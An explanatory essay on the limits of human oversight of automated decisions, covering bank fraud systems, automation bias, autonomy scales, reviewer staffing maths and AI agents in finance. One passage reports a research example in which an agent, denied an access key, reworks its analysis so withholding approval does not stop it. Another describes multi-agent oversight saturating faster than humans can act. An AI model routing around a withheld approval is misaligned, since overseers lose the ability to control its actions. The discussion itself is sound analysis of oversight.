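# How Far Human Oversight of Automated AI Decisions Can Scale

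## Automated decisions and the people who oversee them

An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a person, transaction or case, whether or not a person confirms it. Banks use automated decisions to release payments and approve credit, welfare agencies use them to check who is eligible for benefits, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Human oversight is the part people play in keeping these outcomes right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. This description builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sterz and colleagues tried to work out what makes oversight effective.

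The words "whether or not a person confirms it" matter because an employee may accept a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it. The customer then gets the outcome the computer would have produced alone. The EDPS regards such a decision as in effect automated and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it.

### A payment, from request to effect

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens after a customer pays online with a bank card, using a system modelled on the one that the researchers' industrial partner ran every day. The system has five layers, and people work only in the last one.

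The payment request first goes through conventional security checks, which take a few milliseconds. They check whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the amount, and how many attempts someone has made. Next come blocking rules, which are if-then statements written by fraud investigators. Real rules could not be published, but an invented example would be to deny any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules are fast because they use only the data in the request, not the customer's history. If any rule applies, the bank refuses the payment.

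If none of these rules fires, the bank authorises the payment but keeps checking it. Software compares the purchase with the customer's earlier ones (average spending, number of payments that day, places) and applies scoring rules, which investigators also write. A payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent might score 0.95 out of 1. A statistical model trained on past transactions adds its own estimate of the probability of fraud. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, which covers the same five layers, this stage runs in near real time. That is too late to stop the payment but early enough to block the card before the next one.

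The riskiest payments become alerts for an investigator, the first person involved in the process. The investigator telephones the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent. If it was fraud, the bank blocks the card. The bank adds each label to the data it uses to retrain the model, usually at the end of the day. According to the handbook, some newer systems bypass the investigator when a score is very high and text the cardholder to check the payment instead.

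Banks can treat transfers differently because they can hold them. Since October 2024, British law has let a bank delay an outgoing transfer by up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the payer. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank should use the delay to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and then decide whether to send the money. It must notify the customer and pay any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card bill, but it owes nothing for a missed investment. A score may therefore lead to a refused purchase, a blocked card or a wait of several days, but by far the most common result is that the customer notices nothing.

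The process that produces such decisions is much larger than any single decision. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked with 21.8 million online card payments from 136 days in 2013 and 2014, or about 160,000 a day, of which 0.19% were fraudulent. They agreed with their partner to assume that investigators could check up to 100 cards a day. Those figures are old, and the same handbook's chapter *Real-world data* gives around 400,000 payments and 1,000 frauds a day for a card stream in the summer of 2018.

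Some faults exist only in the process as a whole, and reading single cases more carefully would not reveal them. For software that rates job interviews, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates judging whether a rating suits an individual applicant from judging whether the software works properly for groups of applicants. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a numerical example. If an employer's system invites 40% of the men and 30% of the women who apply, the women's rate is three quarters of the men's, which may break a fairness limit that the system's maker has set. A reviewer would have to compare these rates to notice the problem, and would still need to interpret them. With ten men and ten women, the gap is one invitation, and somebody has to judge whether that is unfairness or chance.

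### Where a person can enter

People can enter the payment process at five points:

- Before any payment arrives, they set the rules. Investigators write the blocking and scoring rules and delete those that raise too many false alarms. One such choice affects every later payment. Their reach has a limit, however: they cannot edit the statistical model by hand, and can only retrain it on new labels.
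- Before a decision takes effect, they approve or refuse it, as when a bank employee examines a held transfer.
- While decisions are taking effect, they watch. An employee might follow the hourly rate of refusals and switch off a rule that has suddenly begun to refuse every payment to one airline.
- Afterwards, they review a sample. The EDPS accepts this as practical where volumes are high, and names the price: the harm may already have happened, and a person whose case falls outside the sample may never learn of an error.
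- On appeal, they hear the customer who objects. Cardholders who dispute a payment reveal frauds that neither the software nor the investigators noticed.

The card investigators do not fit neatly into any of these. They work after the payment but before the next one on the same card, and the software chooses their cases.

Three terms describe the main arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it, as with the held transfer. With a *human on the loop*, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can intervene, like the employee following the refusal rate. In *process supervision*, people oversee a system's limits, aggregate results and failures rather than individual decisions, as when a bank committee sets the score above which a payment triggers an alert, or studies a month of disputes.

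The first two terms are common in policy. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists them as ways to achieve oversight, together with "human-in-command". Usage varies, however. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online text that restates the European definitions, describes human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision. This is a weaker condition than requiring human approval. A bank could enable an employee to intervene in each of 160,000 payments a day, and the employee could intervene in none of them. Requiring approval before a decision takes effect at least guarantees that a person does something in each case.

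Each arrangement has a characteristic weakness. Approval takes time, which rules it out for some products. An instant transfer, for example, should arrive in seconds, too fast for an employee to approve it. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the agreed text of the EU's new payment rules strengthens real-time monitoring of these transfers. Watching needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This is hard with payments, because legitimate ones, such as a house purchase, can also be unusual. The Financial Conduct Authority warns banks that an unusual transaction is a reason to inquire but not necessarily a ground for suspicion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that oversight above the level of individual cases scales well but detects individual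 harm late.

### What oversight is for

People ask for human oversight for at least four reasons. They want someone to catch errors, whether a fraudulent payment that the software released or an honest one that it stopped. They want the affected person to be protected by notice, an explanation and a way to get the outcome changed. They want somebody to be answerable. And they want the organisation to find out when the system itself has gone wrong, for instance because fraudsters have switched to methods that the model does not detect.

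A reviewer can easily meet one of these aims without meeting the others. In the card system, the alerts come only from payments that the bank has already authorised. An investigator who works through them perfectly will catch frauds but do nothing for a customer whose honest purchase was refused by a blocking rule, because that refusal never enters the queue. A complaints officer may resolve every such customer's case, but if nobody counts the complaints, the rule will keep refusing honest payments. Failures in learning can be even harder to notice. If a payment goes undisputed for some period, perhaps a month, the bank's system treats it as genuine by default and adds it to the training data. A fraud that the investigators never saw and the cardholder overlooked therefore becomes an example of an honest payment.

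The widest gap is between having someone answerable for a decision and catching errors in it. A signature identifies the person responsible, whether that person studied the case for an hour or clicked "approve" without reading it. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices when the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

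Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help to locate what went wrong there. An overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real aim of reducing the risk to the people affected. On the EDPS's reading, the Robodebt staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the software, and management's targets had displaced the intention. (One might doubt how free an employee is to override when every override costs throughput, so the freedom was probably thin as well.)

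A signature may be worse than useless if it protects the organisation from blame. The EDPS cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who calls the person who signs a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. It is still worth having someone answerable, since customers need someone to complain to and investigators need someone to question. But a bank's record of who approved a payment does not show that the approval improved anything.

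### Coverage and detection rate

Two quantities keep these matters apart. *Coverage* is the share of decisions that a person reviews. *Detection rate* is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. How much good the review does depends on both, and on which cases reach the reviewer:

share of all wrong decisions corrected = share of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer × detection rate

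The first factor on the right equals coverage, on average, if the organisation picks cases at random, but it can be far higher than coverage if the organisation picks them well.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example of this effect, that software makes 100,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong. At one firm, staff review every decision but correct only a tenth of the errors, so 900 wrong decisions stand. At a second firm, staff review only 5,000 decisions, selected so that they include 400 of the errors. They correct three quarters of those, so 700 wrong decisions stand. The second firm leaves fewer errors uncorrected, although only the first can truthfully claim that a human reviews every decision.

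"A human reviews it" describes coverage, but not the detection rate or the number of false overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct decision into a wrong one. Organisations may prefer to talk about coverage partly because it is easy to measure. A bank, for example, can get it from its case log. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which decisions were wrong, independently of the reviewer. In airport security, software inserts images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener notices. Fraud investigators have the unusual advantage of being able to telephone the cardholder and ask, whereas an employee who reviews a credit refusal cannot check the decision this way.

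Detection rates often fall because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. This bias can affect a reviewer with full authority to disagree, and it does not change coverage. Experimenters have measured it in several professions.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why the reviewer's job is so hard, predates these systems and deals with chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Automation then prepares people badly for that job. Manual skill fades without practice. Knowledge of the process also develops through use, and an operator who has not been controlling the plant lacks a feel for its current state. Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge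 wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Plant managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", so operators can log every reading and still miss almost every problem.

Bainbridge's deeper point is that if engineers install a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. She called the monitor's task impossible if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate.

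This applies only partly to a bank's fraud investigators. They often find fraud in their queue: when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ran their method on the 2013 data, about 35 of every 100 cards it flagged were fraudulent. Investigators also stay in practice because they investigate every day. Bainbridge's operator is much more like an employee who watches a dashboard that is nearly always normal, or one who approves a long series of recommendations that are nearly always right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same pattern among people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out many steps by itself and keeps asking for permission. Users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and long reliance on the software erodes the skills they need to judge it. Bainbridge had already concluded that the most successful automated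 systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

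## Systems that advise and systems that act

An employee who approves recommendations has a different job from one who watches a dashboard, because the first employee's software only advises and the second's acts. Software is an *advisory system* if its output has no effect until a person does something with it. Software acts if a payment goes out, a card stops working or a letter reaches a customer without any further step by a person. An *agentic system* is an AI system that carries out actions itself, often several in sequence, without a person approving each one.

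The test applies to a system as an organisation has installed it. Two banks might use the same fraud model, but one sends the score to an investigator's screen and the other connects it to the control that blocks cards. If the investigators go home for the weekend, a stolen card keeps working at the first bank until they return, while the second bank's system still blocks it.

### What changes when software acts

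When an AI system only advises, a reviewer who catches an error can prevent the harm, but a system that acts can cause harm before anyone has had a chance to look. Suppose that software misreads a customer's monthly salary as £2,400 instead of £4,200 and calculates that the bank should cut her overdraft limit. If the system only advises, an employee who spots the mistake can correct the figure and rerun the calculation in a few minutes. If the system can change the limit itself, her rent payment may fail that evening. The bank can quickly restore the limit, but by then the landlord has gone unpaid, and someone must refund charges and explain what happened.

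One wrong action can also set off others. In TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, a UiPath executive warns that a single incorrect detail could trigger an account restriction, a message to a customer or a report to a regulator before anyone notices. His company sells automation software, but the mechanism is plausible because each later system treats the earlier output as a fact.

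Advisory systems carry risks too, because a correct fraud warning protects nobody if nobody reads it. The risk of letting a system act depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expects firms to automate more routine, easily reversed tasks and to put stronger controls on actions that are high in value or material to a customer. But an action may be reversible only for a time. For example, a bank can fully undo a mistaken change to a customer's address until it posts a new card there.

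### Ten levels, four functions and five roles

Engineers graded this difference long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying how people and computers could share control of machines working under the sea. They proposed ten levels of automation, which later papers usually give in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
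2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

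Systems move from advising to acting between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system acts only if a person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless a person objects. Above level 6, the levels differ mainly in what the person gets to know. The differences among advisory systems also matter. A level 4 system offers a single suggestion, and an employee who sees only that may never think of the alternatives a level 2 system would have listed.

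A single number doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the card-payment system described earlier, software gathers the data and estimates the probability of fraud without human help. For payments that trigger alerts, an investigator then decides whether to block the card. Payroll software has roughly the opposite profile, because people set the salaries and the program sends out payments on a large scale while deciding almost nothing.

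Other fields have built their own scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from the undersea work through the levels that the engineering body SAE defined for self-driving cars to recent scales for AI. It then adopts the one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which a designer means an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

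- As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user answers questions and gives feedback while the agent leads. The user may have no way to take over directly.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action.
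- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The names are easy to misread, because the consultant is the human. The approver level also gives the human less control than its name suggests. In the paper's running example, an agent researching the economic effects of generative AI needs an access key for an analysis tool. If the user does not supply one, the agent changes the analysis to avoid needing the tool, so withholding approval does not stop the work.

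Mills uses these five roles in what he calls an autonomy spectrum, but his version differs on two of them. His observer sets limits in advance, monitors the outcomes and steps in when the system moves outside those limits, whereas the observer described by Feng and colleagues can only switch the system off. His description of the consultant role also varies. In the executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in a later passage the system carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary, which may go beyond advice. If a firm reports being "at the consultant level", a supervisor therefore cannot tell from that whether its software acts or only advises.

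### One loan application at five levels

Suppose a customer asks a bank for £8,000 to buy a car. The table shows how her application would be handled at each level, with a loan officer as the human. "Consultant" has the same meaning as in the executive summary.

| Officer's role | What happens to the application | If the officer does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The officer assesses it and has the system summarise her bank statements. | The application waits. |
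| Collaborator | The system calculates what she can afford while the officer telephones her employer. The officer edits the result. | The system finishes its share, and the application waits. |
| Consultant | The system runs the assessment, asks whether her overtime counts as regular income, and recommends a decision. | The recommendation waits. |
| Approver | The system asks her for documents, orders a credit report, sets the price and prepares an offer for the officer to sign off. | No offer goes out, but she has received the requests and the credit search is on her file. |
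| Observer | The system lends or refuses, within a maximum amount and a price range that the bank has set. The officer follows refusals and arrears. | She has the money or a refusal. |

Effects outside the bank begin at the approver level, before the step the officer approves. They are small, but a full credit search leaves a record that other lenders can see.

The problems also change along the spectrum. For an operator, Mills is concerned with accuracy and appropriate reliance, since the officer may, for example, trust a summary that leaves out a debt. For collaborators and consultants, he adds the concern that the officer may not challenge the system enough, because the system's output now shapes the officer's view. An approver's oversight depends on whether someone chose the right steps to require approval. With an observer, it is hard to establish who consented to what, who is accountable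 and how the customer gets redress, because nobody decided her case individually.

Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. In many of his examples the human is the customer, who might approve a transfer that her AI application has prepared. If the bank's system handles that request at the observer level, no bank employee sees the payment. A human has still approved it, but the customer's role was not to check the bank's side of the decision.

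### Capability, speed and language models

A system's autonomy is separate from its capability, though people often treat one as a measure of the other. A one-line rule that refuses every payment on an unsecured website acts on its own thousands of times a day, while one of the most capable models available may only draft a memo that an employee has to send. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction with the example of an agent that has few powers, because it can use only a calculator, but high autonomy, because it runs unsupervised in the background.

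*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues (2023) link levels of autonomy to levels of general capability and suggest that higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI improves. This view is compatible with separating autonomy from capability if capability limits how much autonomy a sensible firm would grant, and the firm then chooses a level below that limit. Mills expects the limit to rise. He cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of task agents can finish alone has doubled about every seven months, and faster recently.

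Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in measurement than in definition. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a task without a user, then adding human help until it reaches a required score. An agent that succeeds alone gets the highest autonomy level. This measures how much help the agent needs, which closely resembles capability, whereas their definition of autonomy concerns how much user involvement the designer intended. A bank that wants to know whether an agent will stop before paying out a loan needs evidence of that behavior, which this test does not provide.

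Whether a system advises or acts also doesn't depend on its speed. Software that suggests a price to a trader within a millisecond is advisory if the trader must place the order, while a program that reviews credit limits once a month and cuts them by itself is acting. Speed determines whether a person could step in before a decision takes effect, and how many customers an error reaches before someone stops it.

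Automated decision-making is now perhaps most often confused with language models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, run with the FCA, to which 118 firms responded. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but foundation models, the general-purpose kind that includes large language models, accounted for only 17% of uses. So at least 38% of all uses involved automated decision-making without a foundation model. The most common model type was gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees and works well on tables of customer data.

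*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies in seven sectors. In the survey, 59% said their teams' chatbots and virtual agents could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The figure was 56% for both predictive models and robotic process automation (software that clicks through forms according to a script), and 54% for standalone tools that generate text or code, the lowest of the five categories. These are managers' beliefs about their own teams, but they give little reason to think that language models act while other systems only advise.

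A blocking rule still differs from an agent built on a language model, because an investigator can read the rule and know everything it will do. Nobody can list in advance every step an agent might choose, so its overseers must limit what it can do or watch what it does. Mills complains that firms apply "agentic" loosely, including to old rules-based workflows, and he reserves it for systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input.

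### Cases near the line

A recommendation that staff almost always accept is still advice by the test, because nothing happens until someone clicks. But if staff click without thinking, this is "quasi-automation", which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards as in effect automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA where lenders drew strongly on them.

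The acceptance rate cannot show whether reviewers are really checking a system's recommendations. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer accepts 99% and a reviewer who reads nothing accepts 100%, a difference that chance could hide. Their detection rates, the share of wrong recommendations each one catches, are 100% and 0%. For judging errors, it seems right to treat a system whose reviewers correct almost none of its mistakes as one that acts. Requiring an employee to click to approve each recommendation still has one practical use, because the employee can stop approving them if the software suddenly recommends refusing everybody.

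A system that acts unless someone objects is at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, and it counts as a system that acts. An insurer's software, for example, might close a claim after 14 days unless a handler intervenes. If a handler studies every claim within that time, customers may notice no difference from a system that requires approval. But if the handler is ill, claims pile up under an approval rule and someone complains about the delay, whereas under the default the software closes them and the figures look normal. Designers who choose a default accept some unreviewed mistakes to avoid delays, which is sometimes right, as when a delay would hurt customers more than an occasional mistake.

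The hardest case is an agent that takes twenty steps by itself and submits the twenty-first for approval. In an insurance example from TechRadar, one agent collects evidence, compares it with the policy and sends the claim for extra scrutiny, and another contacts the customer or recommends withholding payment. It is unclear which of these steps was the consequential decision. The claims handler who approves the last step may only be ratifying a choice that an agent made when it selected the evidence.

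Small error rates add up over such a chain. Suppose each of twenty steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step repairs them. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one case in three would reach the approver with a mistake in it, perhaps in a document left out of the summary. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the true figure could be better, but an approver who reviews only the summary has not checked the steps behind it.

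When a system takes twenty steps and a human approves only the final payment, it makes little sense to classify the whole system as either advising or acting. Some steps, such as writing to the customer, affect the outside world, so the system has acted without approval. Others, such as choosing which policy clause to apply, affect only what the approver sees. The approver's power over the payment depends on being able to go back to the evidence.

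### How much autonomy financial firms grant

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series that it runs with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report several kinds of use:

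| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 46% of firms with at least one agent that executes actions within predefined rules may matter more than the 2% that most headlines took up, which is about two of the 105 firms. On the natural reading, such an agent acts rather than only advises, even though its limits are narrow. Still, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that most of the deployed agents recommend actions while people decide and execute.

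Firms are most cautious about using agents where a mistake would directly affect a customer or a ledger. Sixteen per cent used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Trading firms have used algorithms to place orders for decades, so the restriction presumably applies to AI that chooses what to buy and sell.

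The 2024 survey also contains a figure of 2%, but it isn't comparable with the 2026 figure. In 2024, firms described their uses of all types of AI, and 2% of those uses involved fully autonomous decision-making. (Of the 55% with some automated decision-making, the Bank classed 24% as semi-autonomous, meaning that people oversee critical or ambiguous decisions.) The 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

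Surveys across other industries report much higher numbers. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), which surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. British financial firms may well be more cautious than the average organisation. The wording could also explain part of the gap, since an agent that pays a routine invoice under a fixed limit initiates a financial transaction but would hardly count as broadly autonomous.

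## The argument that people cannot review every decision

Firms that let software act without approval can defend the choice by pointing to volume, since no staff could read so many decisions. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Automated decisions multiply faster than reviewers' working hours.
2. A review that is able to find an error takes some minimum time.
3. Below that time, review turns into approval.
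4. Therefore, at high volume, an organisation cannot have both full coverage and real review.

A bank may already make too many decisions for its staff to read, even if its volume has been flat for years, so the conclusion doesn't depend on growth alone. Growth matters because it is the reason hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem.

### How many reviewers full coverage takes

Four quantities determine the size of the team:

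reviewers needed = decisions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Suppose a bank makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a day, each review takes three minutes, and each reviewer has six productive hours, or 360 minutes, a day. Reviewing every decision would require 1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 360, or about 8,333 reviewers working each day. Reviewing 1% would require about 84. If the software runs all year and each employee works 220 days, the bank would have to employ about 13,800 people to review every decision.

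The number of reviewers needed depends as much on the time per review as on the number of decisions. Reviewing all million decisions takes 1,389 people at 30 seconds each and 27,778 at ten minutes each. The card-payment stream described earlier, with about 160,000 payments a day, would need about 1,333 people at three minutes per payment. The study of that stream assumed that investigators could check up to 100 cards a day, which is less than a day's work for one person at three minutes per card.

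The same formula gives the time per decision when the staff is fixed. If the bank tells its 84 reviewers to cover all one million decisions, they have 1.8 seconds for each, and the bank can still report 100% coverage. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more and more AI-written material, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, either some cases go unread or all of them get less attention. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. L is the hard quantity to estimate, because it depends on which errors the reviewer is supposed to find.

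### Why reviewers need spare time

The headcount formula gives a minimum, because it assumes that a case is always waiting when a reviewer becomes free and that nobody minds how long the case has waited. Real cases arrive unevenly. Take one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that also vary at random (many short, a few long). If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, the standard result from queueing theory is:

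mean wait before review begins = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) average review times

When a reviewer's load is ρ, an arriving case has, on average, ρ/(1 − ρ) cases ahead of it, including the one under review, and each takes one average review time. With three-minute reviews, the average wait is 12 minutes (4 review times) at 80% load and 57 minutes (19 review times) at 95%. Raising the load from 80% to 95% therefore adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but makes customers wait nearly five times as long. At 100% load, the queue has no stable average length. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise by the same proportion.

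Large teams have much shorter waits. When 84 reviewers share one queue and each is busy 95% of the time, the mean wait is less than a quarter of a review time, or under 45 seconds, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. Queueing is therefore a weak objection to a central review department, though a serious one where cases depend on a lone specialist, such as the only employee who may approve large transfers. A team of any size that keeps receiving 10% more cases than it can clear will fall another tenth of a day's work behind every day.

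AI agents can create such an overload quickly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems in which several agents interact. This could happen through queueing. Suppose an employee receives 15 approval requests an hour and spends three minutes on each. The load is 75%, and a request waits nine minutes on average. If a second agent starts reacting to the first one's output and adds six requests an hour, the load rises to 105%, and the queue grows for as long as both agents run, even though no single request has become harder.

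The second agent might also belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues mainly argue that an organisation loses the ability to apply some controls as its agents deal with outside agents. A bank can slow down its own software, but it has less control over how often its customers' software makes requests.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists have a formula for a person who supervises machines instead of reading cases. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed measuring *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can handle, from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to set it going again. While one machine works alone, the person can serve others:

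fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

If a machine runs for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can handle 11 machines. If it runs for 40 minutes instead, or needs only one minute of help, one person can handle 21.

With 11 machines, however, the person is never idle, and the machines would have to need help one after another, with no overlap. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of several unmanned aircraft, corrected the formula to account for waiting. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In its simplest form, the correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time. If machines wait two minutes on average, the fan-out in the example drops from 11 to 1 + 20/4, or 6.

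The best-known staffing ratio comes from driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote-assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Staff answer requests that cars send in uncertain situations, but they do not monitor the cars, and a car can use or reject their advice. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so even if all 70 people on duty worked nonstop, they could spend less than two minutes on the average ride.

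Nobody outside the companies can apply the fan-out formula to these cars. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven American companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes the staffing figure as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. That seems right for driving time. But two minutes per ride could mean one two-minute request or a dozen ten-second ones, and a passenger might judge the car's independence differently depending on which it was.

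The ratios also differ widely between companies and years. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule. ChoZan's *WeRide*, a profile of a Chinese company, gives one person per 10 vehicles in 2024 and one per 40 in 2025. Both are second-hand accounts, and the companies may count staff differently. Waymo's fleet had passed 3,800 vehicles by September 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, but the article's only figure for remote-assistance staff is the one from February, so a ratio of the two would mix dates.

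Fan-out measures how many machines a person can serve, so it can be high even when the service is bad. The operators assured the senator's staff that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### Whether volume must outrun the reviewers

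Naito answers the suggestion of hiring more reviewers with a short proof. Let the total work of reviewing grow by a fixed percentage g each year, while the institution adds the same number of reviewers each year. Compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth, however much spare capacity the institution starts with. If the team doesn't grow at all, the time until it is full is:

years until full = ln(capacity ÷ load at the start) ÷ ln(1 + g)

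If the review work grows 30% a year, doubling the team delays the point at which reviewers fall behind by 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the work by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that hiring is linear. A company whose decisions grow by 30% a year could also enlarge its review team by 30% a year, if each decision earned enough to pay for its own review. Lenders did something like this when a loan officer decided every application. Naito grants that reviewers who multiply as fast as the work would never fall behind, and regards this as unrealistic for trained staff when AI produces the work. For a business, though, the obstacle is probably more often the cost of a review than a shortage of people.

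The evidence for rapid growth comes mostly from places that accept submissions from anyone. Naito cites research on more than two million preprints, in which authors who started using language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is weak evidence of a trend. Naito also leaves out institutions that control their own caseload, such as a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI for diagnosis. A bank controls only part of its caseload. It decides how often to re-examine overdraft limits, but not how many payments its customers make or how many loan applications their software sends.

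An institution can also limit what comes in, which is what Flow-by-Flow proposes for patent offices, courts and journals. The design has three parts.

The institution first estimates the work in each submission from its numbers of claims, pages and cited references, without judging its content. It divides each number by the median for past submissions, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together, using weights that it can estimate from recorded review times. If all the weights are 1, a patent application with twice the median on all three counts scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but very few pages and references scores 10. Without the minimum of 1, its low page and reference counts would reduce that score to 0.4.

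The institution also caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Finally, anyone who exceeds the score threshold or a personal allowance must wait, as an identified person, to make each extra submission. The institution requires waiting instead of a fee because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would shut out many others.

The cap protects the reviewers however many submissions arrive, but a backlog can still form. If demand keeps compounding, the share of submissions the institution admits has to fall towards zero. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed values, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Most runs lose that advantage if the effect on the workload fades within about six years. Naito therefore presents the design as a way to gain time.

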